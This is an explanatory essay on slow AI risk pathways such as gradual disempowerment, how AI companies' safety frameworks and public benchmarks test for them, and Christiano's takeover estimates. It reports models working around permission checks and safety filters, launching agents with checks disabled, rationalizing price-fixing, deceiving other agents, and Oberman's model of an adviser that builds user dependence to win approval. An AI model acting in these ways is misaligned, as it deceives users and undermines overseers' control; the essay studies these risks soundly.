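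Even within the same panel, the ranking of overreliance on AI depended on the question. It came eighth when all the experts could choose the three risks that worried them most, and twentieth when only those with relevant expertise rated its severity. The difference in who could answer may explain part of the gap, but people may also worry about a common, moderate harm more than its severity rating would suggest.

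RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that only 3 percent of AI researchers named out-of-control AI that threatens human existence as their single greatest worry, compared with 11 percent for malicious use and 7 percent for jobs. The other 97 percent don't necessarily consider extinction impossible. Someone could give it a 5 percent chance and still worry more about misinformation, which is already here.

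Survey questions can also be too vague. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the machine learning researcher Tim van Erven says he regretted taking part in a survey by the research group AI Impacts because it asked about extinction without naming a mechanism. Katja Grace, who led the survey, replied that it's worth finding out whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern. Both have a point, but knowing whether most researchers are concerned is little help in choosing between pathways.

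Forecasters can avoid some of this by predicting events that anyone can check later. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a panel survey from May and June 2026 with separate questions on AI disasters, losses from cybercrime and the chance that large economies become authoritarian. Many of the questions specified how fast AI would progress. If forecasters gave a country a 10 percent chance of becoming authoritarian with slow progress and 15 percent with fast progress, the 5-point difference would be their estimate of how much the faster progress adds to the risk. Forecasters need similar questions about gradual disempowerment, such as whether taxes on labor will fall below a fifth of a government's revenue by a certain year.

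### Who answers

People who study AI risk are likely to be worried about it, since that may be why they study it. Saeri and colleagues recruited partly through a public self-nomination form, and only 20 percent of those invited through trackable channels completed the survey. Experts rated the risks they claimed to know, which may be the ones that worry them most. Earlier research found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do.

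Surveying AI researchers in general creates the opposite problem. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts had little exposure to the main ideas in AI safety, and that those least familiar with them were also the least concerned. The arguments may persuade people who learn them, or worried people may be more likely to learn them. A one-time survey can't show which explanation is right. Surveying the same people before and after they read the strongest arguments on both sides would help.

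The Delphi study and the forecasting panel also predate the advances of late 2026, which have changed at least one prominent researcher's view of what is urgent.

### Christiano's warning and the case for the slow pathways

In 2019, Paul Christiano described a slow loss of control. In November 2026, he opened a series of lectures in Toronto by warning of a high risk of AI takeover within three years. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes him as saying the chance would be "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible. He used "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing goals would be in charge on Earth, and that nobody who wanted to stop them could.

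In a podcast interview a week later, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he put the risk over the next year nearer to 10 percent than 1 percent, and significantly higher if developers raced ahead without precautions. This is roughly consistent with his earlier figure of 50 percent over three years, which would be about 21 percent a year if spread evenly, because he expects much of the risk to come after the first year. He also saw about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slowed down.

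Christiano had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation but said he was speaking as a private citizen. He wants AI companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect those algorithms from theft, which might take six to 12 months. He admitted that few people share this view (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). Like MacAskill's estimates, his numbers are one well-informed person's judgment.

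He didn't say that his slow scenario was wrong. But if superintelligence arrives within a year or two, there may be little time for institutions to drift before a takeover becomes possible. His definition of takeover also doesn't specify a speed, so a production web that nobody could stop might meet it even if people had handed over control one contract at a time.

Other researchers want the slow pathways to get more attention now. One, quoted by CBS News, calls gradual disempowerment "a civilization-scale problem". 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization, is very uncertain how likely the scenarios are and which remedies would work, but it thinks more people should study them.

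One can believe that takeover is the larger risk and still think the next researcher should work on something else. Suppose, purely for illustration, that takeover is a 30 percent risk with 1,000 people working on it, while gradual disempowerment is a 3 percent risk with 30 people. If an extra person's contribution is proportional to the risk divided by the number already working on it, the contributions compare as follows:

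- takeover: 30 / 1,000 = 0.03
- gradual disempowerment: 3 / 30 = 0.1

If there were a 50% chance that a takeover happens first, the figure for gradual disempowerment would halve to 0.05, which is still larger than the figure for takeover. But if progress on gradual disempowerment were also only half as easy, its figure would fall to 0.025, and the figure for takeover would be larger. The choice between the two problems therefore depends on the risks themselves, how many people already work on each problem, and how much they can achieve.

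### What work on the slow pathways consists of

Much of this research tries to measure influence. *Who's in Charge?* looked for distorted decisions in chat logs, and Sahoo proposed an index of human influence over culture. Kulveit and colleagues also want researchers to identify warning signs in advance, because each small change can otherwise look harmless compared with the one before.

Institutional design aims to keep governments and companies dependent on people, or at least answerable to them. Kulveit and colleagues propose requiring human oversight, taxing AI revenue progressively and strengthening democratic processes. Forethought's report on coups and the work by Irwin, Wu and Barez on taxes also belong to this area.

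Other projects aim to build AI that supports human judgment. One proposal is an AI delegate that would represent a person's interests and be capable enough to compete with other AI systems. For example, a tenant's delegate could read a 60-page lease and negotiate with the landlord's software in seconds. The delegate would have to stay loyal to the tenant and still be as fast and effective as its rivals, because people would be under pressure to replace one that fell behind. The 2026 experiments that trained models to discount repeated evidence address a narrower problem.

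Research on cooperation examines what happens when many agents interact. The Cooperative AI Foundation classified the possible failures in 2025, Microsoft built a simulated marketplace, and *Institutional AI* tested ways to control collusion. Kulveit and colleagues propose a broader study of "ecosystem alignment", or whether a whole society of people and AI systems keeps serving human values.

Safety teams at AI companies can do only part of this work. Saeri and colleagues argue that safeguards on individual models can't fix problems that come from market structure, which call for competition policy and labor protections. Economists, historians and political scientists may therefore be as useful here as machine learning researchers.

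### Why it is hard to count

80,000 Hours names four organizations where people might do relevant research: Forethought, Rethink Priorities, the funder Coefficient Giving, and the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group, which led the *Gradual Disempowerment* paper. The list is only a selection and includes no figures for staff or spending, so it is weak evidence that the field is small.

The Delphi study gives the opposite impression. Of its 272 experts, 127 claimed expertise in loss of human agency, slightly more than the 125 who claimed it in AI that pursues its own goals. Only 80 claimed it in power centralization. These numbers are a weak measure of research effort, because experts could choose as many risks as they liked. The average expert chose more than eight, so adding up the categories would count people repeatedly.

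Counting documented risks is no better a way to measure research effort. The MIT AI Risk Repository, which supplied the study's categories, collects 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks and sorts most of them into 24 groups. A risk could appear in every framework because it is easy to list, even if hardly anyone is working on it.

The repository also has no single category for gradual disempowerment, so work on it would be scattered:

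| Project | Closest categories in the repository |
|---|---|
| *Who's in Charge?* | Overreliance, or loss of human agency |
| Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups | Power centralization |
| Irwin, Wu and Barez on taxing AI | Inequality and unemployment, or governance failure |
| Sahoo's index of cultural influence | Loss of human agency, or devaluation of human effort |
| Microsoft's simulated marketplace | Multi-agent risks |

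A search for papers with "gradual disempowerment" in the title would miss all five. If the search instead covered everything in these categories, it would include much of labor economics and many studies of chatbot overuse, which might give the impression that the slow pathways get plenty of attention.

Funding is also hard to sort by problem. A grant for making models easier to interpret could help prevent a takeover, reveal a coup plotter's hidden instructions and let a welfare claimant challenge a decision. Assigning the whole grant to takeover would make the other two problems look neglected, while assigning it in full to all three would count the money three times. It would be fairer to divide each grant or working week among the problems it addresses, and to publish the rule for dividing it so that others could see how the totals change under a different one.

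## What AI evaluations and safety frameworks test

Research on the slow pathways will protect people only if someone uses it to check for problems and acts on the results. AI companies already do this for some dangers. For example, they test whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon and choose safeguards based on the result. A *safety framework* is a set of written rules, from a developer or a government, that links test results to safeguards or release decisions.

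How well a pathway is covered depends on the answers to three questions:

1. Is there a defined quantity to watch?
2. Does anyone measure it repeatedly?
3. Does a decision depend on the result?

Workers' share of income does well on the first two questions because statisticians publish it every quarter, but badly on the third because no law requires anyone to act if it falls below 45 percent. Good coverage of a danger doesn't mean that the danger is large or that the safeguards against it work.

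### What Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind test

Anthropic has revised its framework five times in 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, has four thresholds:

- A model could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons.
- A model could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind.
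- AI systems that people rely on heavily could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely.
- AI could automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of large teams of top researchers.

Anthropic defines the last threshold most precisely. AI meets the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times their cost, or if automation plausibly doubles the rate of AI progress. For example, if a combined measure of computing power and efficiency normally grew ninefold in a year, it would grow about 81-fold at double the rate, because two years of progress would fit into one.

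Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 shows the thresholds in use. Testers concluded that the model could help someone with basic training make a known weapon but couldn't replace the rare experts needed to make a new one. Anthropic released the public version, Claude Fable 5.1, with the same biological safeguards as its predecessor.

The decision about sabotage depends less directly on test scores. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a risk report in which it explains how dangerous it thinks its models are and why. The chief executive and one other officer decide whether the assessment is adequate. The board and an oversight trust must also approve the assessment if the company relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk from other developers' models.

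Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in February that it was increasingly difficult to rule out that a model had crossed a threshold for automated research, and that the judgment was more subjective than the company would like. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company's best task-based tests of this ability have since become *saturated*, meaning that models score too close to the maximum for the tests to distinguish between them. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* adds that the company's risk reports make it more transparent but still rely largely on self-reporting.

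OpenAI and Google DeepMind have similar frameworks. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) compares the versions in force in November 2025. OpenAI's framework tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. A model rated "High" needs adequate safeguards before release, and one rated "Critical" needs them during development too. Google DeepMind's framework covers weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated AI research and models that might undermine human control.

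Companies mostly use "loss of control" to mean losing control of an AI system. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control more broadly, as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By that definition, people can lose control without any AI gaining it. If a shared software fault stopped food deliveries to a city, its residents would have lost control of something they care about, even though no AI had disobeyed anyone. A test of whether a model can escape monitoring wouldn't detect that danger.

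Power concentration gets more attention than the other slow pathways. Anthropic recommends that developers whose models can automate research restrict what insiders, including the chief executive, can do with them. It also plans to keep records of all critical development work and have AI search them for suspicious behavior by staff and for training that departs from Claude's published constitution. These checks might catch someone giving a model secret loyalties. But the limits on insiders are one of Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't commit to following alone.

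### Three ways to treat manipulation

The companies differ on whether manipulation belongs among the most serious risks. Anthropic's scaling policy has no threshold for manipulation, but according to the company's *Voluntary commitments*, it assesses harmful manipulation under a separate compliance framework. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in its framework in April 2025 and has since relied on other measures, such as usage rules and investigations of misuse. Google DeepMind added manipulation to its framework in September 2025. It is concerned that someone could use a model to change people's beliefs and behavior in high-stakes situations, on a scale that causes severe harm.

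A test may not give a usable result. Before releasing Mythos 5.1, Anthropic tested a version without safeguards in simulated influence campaigns. The model scored in the range associated with the second tier of harmful manipulation, but Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive. The test appeared to be saturated, which would leave it unable to distinguish between higher levels of capability, and its targets were simulated people.

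Influence campaigns are also deliberate misuse. In many of the chats that Sharma and colleagues studied, nobody was trying to manipulate anyone.

### What governments and outside assessors check

In the European Union, developers of the most capable general-purpose models can use the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) to demonstrate that they comply with the AI Act, although following it isn't conclusive proof. The code names four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. It also requires developers to use a structured process to identify others.

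That process could cover the slow pathways. The code's list of tendencies to consider includes AI systems that collude or fail to coordinate with each other. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) summarizes the rule that developers must base decisions to develop, release or use a model on whether its systemic risks are acceptable. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) adds that safeguards must cover the model's whole life, including after release. If a developer identified widespread dependence on AI as a systemic risk, it would have to consider that risk both before and after release. But developers identify many of the risks themselves, and they have little commercial reason to identify more.

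California's law leaves less room for gradual harm. As Anthropic explains, it requires frontier developers to publish a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risks. The law defines these risks by the harm from a single incident, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A loss of influence spread over 20 years wouldn't qualify, however large it became.

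The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is broader and covers labor markets and human autonomy as well as weapons and cyberattacks. It is meant to inform governments, so no decision automatically depends on its findings.

Outsiders check some of the companies' conclusions. Anthropic reports that AI safety researchers at METR tested Mythos 5.1, and that their findings were consistent with Anthropic's view that the risk from automated AI research is low. This test also covered a risk that the company already monitors.

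Outside assessors have also begun working inside AI companies. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six people from the nonprofit METR had received access similar to an employee's. In November, OpenAI published *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR and three other organizations. Assessors who stay for months could observe things that a test before release can't show, such as whether researchers still understand the AI-written plans they approve. Whether they check this depends on what their agreements cover.

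### What nearly 195,000 benchmark questions leave out

Companies often use public *benchmarks*, standard sets of questions, to describe what their models can do. Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025), in *Bench-2-CoP*, checked how many of these questions match the capabilities and tendencies listed in the EU code. They collected 194,955 questions from six benchmarks, five of which appear often in companies' reports. Experts labeled a sample of 597 questions, and the researchers chose the AI model that agreed with them best to label the full set. These are some of the totals:

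| Category in the EU code | Questions |
|---|---|
| Making up false information | More than 104,000 |
| Discriminatory bias | About 56,000 |
| Manipulating, persuading or deceiving people | 642 |
| Seeking power or harmfully resisting changes to goals | 15 |
| Acting autonomously | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Colluding with other AI systems | 0 |
| Failing to coordinate, or coming into conflict, with other AI systems | 0 |

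Even the large numbers overstate coverage. Any wrong answer to a factual question can count as making something up, so an ordinary history exam becomes a test of that tendency. Prandi and colleagues also grouped the categories under the code's four risks and reported 88.2 percent coverage for harmful manipulation, but that figure includes questions on false information and bias. Only 0.3 percent of all the questions are directly about manipulation.

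The zeros apply only to public benchmarks. The study left out tests by companies and outside evaluators, which cover some of the missing categories. Anthropic's September system card, for example, has a chapter on whether the model could evade safeguards. There is less evidence that these tests cover collusion. The card lists its multi-agent tests under capabilities, next to coding and mathematics, and a team of agents could do well on such tests while colluding to keep prices high.

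### Tests that come closer to the slow pathways

In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tried to measure whether AI assistants support *human agency*, a person's ability to shape their own future through deliberate action. They chose six behaviors, had a language model write 500 requests for each, and tested 25 models on them. OpenAI's o3 model graded each response, starting from ten points and deducting some for each fault.

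| Behavior | What a good response does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding value manipulation | Respects an unusual preference, such as a love of palindromes | 42.1% |
| Correcting misinformation | Points out a false statement without being asked | 39.6% |
| Deferring important decisions | Leaves a choice such as quitting a job to the user | 39.2% |
| Encouraging learning | Guides a student without giving away the answer | 33.5% |
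| Maintaining social boundaries | Declines to become a user's partner or financial adviser | 33.0% |
| Asking clarifying questions | Asks for missing information before answering | 24.2% |

In one test, a statistics student wanted help understanding a result but didn't want it explained directly. A model that suggested an experiment and asked guiding questions scored ten out of ten, while another that just explained the result scored zero.

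No company did well on everything. Anthropic's models had the highest scores overall but the lowest for avoiding value manipulation. They scored an average of 59.5 percent for leaving important decisions to the user, compared with 26.1 percent for OpenAI's models and 17.8 percent for xAI's.

Repeating the test on successive models also showed that results can become outdated within about a year. Claude 3.5 models scored about 90 percent for maintaining social boundaries, while Claude 4 models scored between 12 and 24 percent.

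The scores depend on debatable choices about what to reward. An experienced user may prefer a good guess to a clarifying question, and companion apps are designed to form the kind of relationship that lowers a score here. To check o3's grading, Sturgeon and colleagues had 468 people assess 900 of the responses. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, o3's agreement with the average human score was 0.58, while individual people's agreement with the average of the others was 0.32. The o3 scores were therefore a reasonable substitute for the group's average, although people often disagreed with one another.

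Every test consisted of a single request and response, so the benchmark can't show whether someone becomes more dependent over a year. Sturgeon and colleagues discourage developers from treating the scores as targets, which is sensible because a company could raise its score by making its assistant ask pointless questions. But following that advice makes it harder to tie a release decision to the benchmark.

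Sycophancy tests, which measure whether a model flatters or agrees with users too readily, overlap with this work. Chin and colleagues report that xAI measures sycophancy and treats it as a tendency that might make loss of control worse. A developer could use such a test to find an assistant that endorses a user's every suspicion, but the test, like ratings of single chats, could miss a small influence on each of millions of users.

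Some safety tests put a model among other participants. In February 2026, Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* reported that Claude Opus 4.6 seemed more willing than earlier models to manipulate or deceive other participants in certain tests when told to focus single-mindedly on a narrow objective. Anthropic's business evaluation, in which Claude Fable 5 rationalized price-fixing, was similar. These tests resemble the pricing experiments by Fish and colleagues, since the misconduct followed an ordinary instruction to pursue a goal. They can show how an agent treats others during one exercise, but not how a market changes once most of its participants are agents.

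### Why a test before release can miss a slow effect

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) examines what happens if people gradually stop using their freedom to ignore an AI that can only give advice. Such an AI seems safe because people have that freedom. But someone might ask an assistant for driving directions, find that it is usually right and stop checking. A year later, they follow every turn and couldn't work out the route alone.

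Reliance, ε, is the share of a person's behavior that follows the advice. In Oberman's model, it changes from one round to the next as follows:

ε(t+1) = (1 − δ) ε(t) + η (1 − ε(t))

Reliance fades at a rate δ, and η is how strongly a message encourages reliance. An ordinary answer has an η of zero. A flattering answer, or one designed to make the person come back, has a higher η but is slightly less useful.

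In Oberman's example, an adviser tries to maximize its user's approval. A message that builds dependence lowers approval by 0.1 points now but raises reliance from zero to 1 percent, and reliance doesn't fade. People who rely on the adviser more also rate it higher, so the message adds 0.01 points in every later round. The adviser values each round 5 percent less than the one before.

The later gains from building dependence are worth about 0.097 points if 14 rounds remain, which is less than the initial loss, and about 0.102 points if 15 remain, which is more. The best strategy is therefore never to build dependence in a 15-round session but to start building it in a 16-round session, so a tester who ran only sessions of 15 rounds or fewer would not detect the problem.

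With no limit on the number of rounds, the adviser's best strategy is to build dependence for 64 rounds, until the person follows the advice about 47 percent of the time. If the adviser discounted the future by only 1 percent a round, it would keep building dependence until the person followed the advice about 90 percent of the time. In this example the advice always points to an easy task that the person doesn't value, so each increase in reliance is a loss for the person.

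A safety check that looks at one message at a time would approve every step, even as the person's reliance on the adviser keeps growing. It confirms only that no message can shift behavior by more than the person's current reliance, which is true by definition. Oberman shows that a firm outside limit on reliance would restrict how much control the person can lose, and that wiping the adviser's memory often enough would remove the incentive to build dependence. These measures would not undo harm that had already happened, and they would make a helpful assistant less useful.

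Oberman's model proves what can happen but includes no data on how often it does. It assumes that reliance raises approval. Sharma and colleagues found positive ratings that fit this assumption, although the preference model they tested didn't reward disempowering answers. Oberman's model also leaves out people who use advice to form a better plan of their own, and people whose skills fade even though the adviser isn't trying to make them dependent.

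Oberman's guarantees apply to one adviser and one person, but the timing problem gets worse with more advisers and more people. Suppose a company would cancel any release that raised the share of government decisions made without human review by 10 percentage points. Ten releases that each raised it by 4 points would all pass, but together they would raise it by 40 points. Other companies' models could add to the rise without any company seeing the total. A test on the day of release also can't show what happens when every ministry uses the model, because none does yet.

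### Should AI developers be responsible for this at all?

One reply is that slow effects on society are a job for other institutions. Statisticians track wages, financial regulators look for shared weaknesses in markets, and auditors and ombudsmen examine how agencies treat people. Anthropic doesn't intend its scaling policy to be comprehensive and leaves other concerns to its usage rules and its research on AI's effects on society. There is also a democratic argument for this division of labor, since an unelected company that held back a model because it expected wages to fall would be making economic policy for the public.

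The reply is persuasive about who should decide, but these institutions aren't equally ready. Financial supervision comes closest to full coverage because authorities such as the Bank of England are developing stress tests and have powers over the firms they supervise. Economic statistics are published regularly but don't trigger any action by themselves. Public audit often comes after the harm, and officials can mislead the auditor, as happened with Robodebt.

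All three would also need information that mainly AI companies have, such as how much money agents spend and how often users overrule them. Developers could therefore have a duty to report this information even if elected governments made the decisions.

Kulveit and colleagues propose measures of human influence for the economy, culture and the state. They consider workers' share of income too narrow on its own, because it doesn't show who makes economic decisions. Some of their other proposals already have partial data:

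| Proposed measure | Data available now |
|---|---|
| Share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI | Apparently no regular figures |
| Spending by AI systems without human supervision | Apparently no public totals, though companies that run agents could count it |
| Share of widely consumed content made mainly by AI | Deezer's figures for its own music service, but little that is comparable for text |
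| Extent and depth of relationships between people and AI | Occasional studies of chat logs and surveys |
| Complexity of laws, as a sign of whether people can understand them | Researchers can calculate it, but laws also become complex for other reasons |
| AI's role in courts, policymaking and security | Scattered news reports and official announcements |
| Whether democratic processes still affect outcomes | Yearly ratings of democracies, which don't isolate the effect of AI |

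It is hard to measure what share of decisions AI makes, in large part because researchers can define an AI decision differently. If a manager approves an AI's plan after reading it for ten seconds, one researcher might count that as a human decision and another as the AI's. Depending on the definition, the same company could report that AI makes 5 percent of its decisions or 80 percent. Recording how often managers change or reject a plan would be easier to standardize, although a low rate could mean that the plans are good or that managers approve them without reading them.

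### How the pathways compare

The first two rows of this table are familiar dangers, included for comparison.

| Pathway | Is there a defined quantity? | Does anyone measure it repeatedly? | Does a decision depend on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Yes: how much a model helps people make them | Yes: companies test major new models | Yes: results affect safeguards and access |
| AI that seeks control | Partly: tests measure sabotage and evasion, but hidden goals are hard to detect | Yes: companies test major new models | Partly: executives weigh an argument, with no fixed passing score |
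| Gradual disempowerment | Partly: workers' share of income is defined, but influence isn't | Partly: income figures are regular, but figures on decisions are missing | No: no level of either requires action |
| Value lock-in | No: studies track changes in values, but not how hard they are to reverse | No: the studies so far are isolated | No: nobody has set a limit |
| Power concentration | Partly: Anthropic has a threshold for automated research, but not for how much power a few people hold | Partly: its risk reports are regular but cover one company | Partly: crossing the threshold calls for limits on insiders, which the company can't promise alone |
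| Correlated failure | Partly: researchers can count shared errors, but not how many essential services would fail together | Partly: Britain surveys financial firms every two years, and other sectors have less | Partly: financial regulators can act, but their tests for AI are still in development |
| Institutional drift | Partly: agencies could count how often staff overrule AI and how often appeals succeed | No: there is apparently no regular series across agencies | No: a low rate of overruling triggers no review |
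| Incoherent or reckless systems | Yes: researchers can measure inconsistent errors and broken rules | Partly: Anthropic monitors rule-breaking, but tests of incoherence are mostly research | Partly: incidents affect Anthropic's risk rating, but no fixed rate blocks a release |

Evaluations cover reckless systems better than the other slow pathways because a company can observe each system individually. Anthropic's monitoring found that Mythos 5.1 had worked around broken permission checks or safety filters, or launched other agents with the checks disabled, in fewer than 0.01 percent of the outputs it examined. Anthropic says the model was trying to finish the user's task and had no independent goal. After earlier incidents in cybersecurity tests, the company had raised its estimate of the catastrophic risk posed by misaligned models from "very low" to "low".

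A yes in every column doesn't guarantee protection. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes an eleven-month gap in one of the company's safety filters that Anthropic had missed. When it found the gap, it raised its rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. It could correct the rating because it had already defined the risk and promised to keep reviewing it. If staff at a welfare office stopped overruling its software, there might be no record of how often they used to overrule it and nobody responsible for checking.
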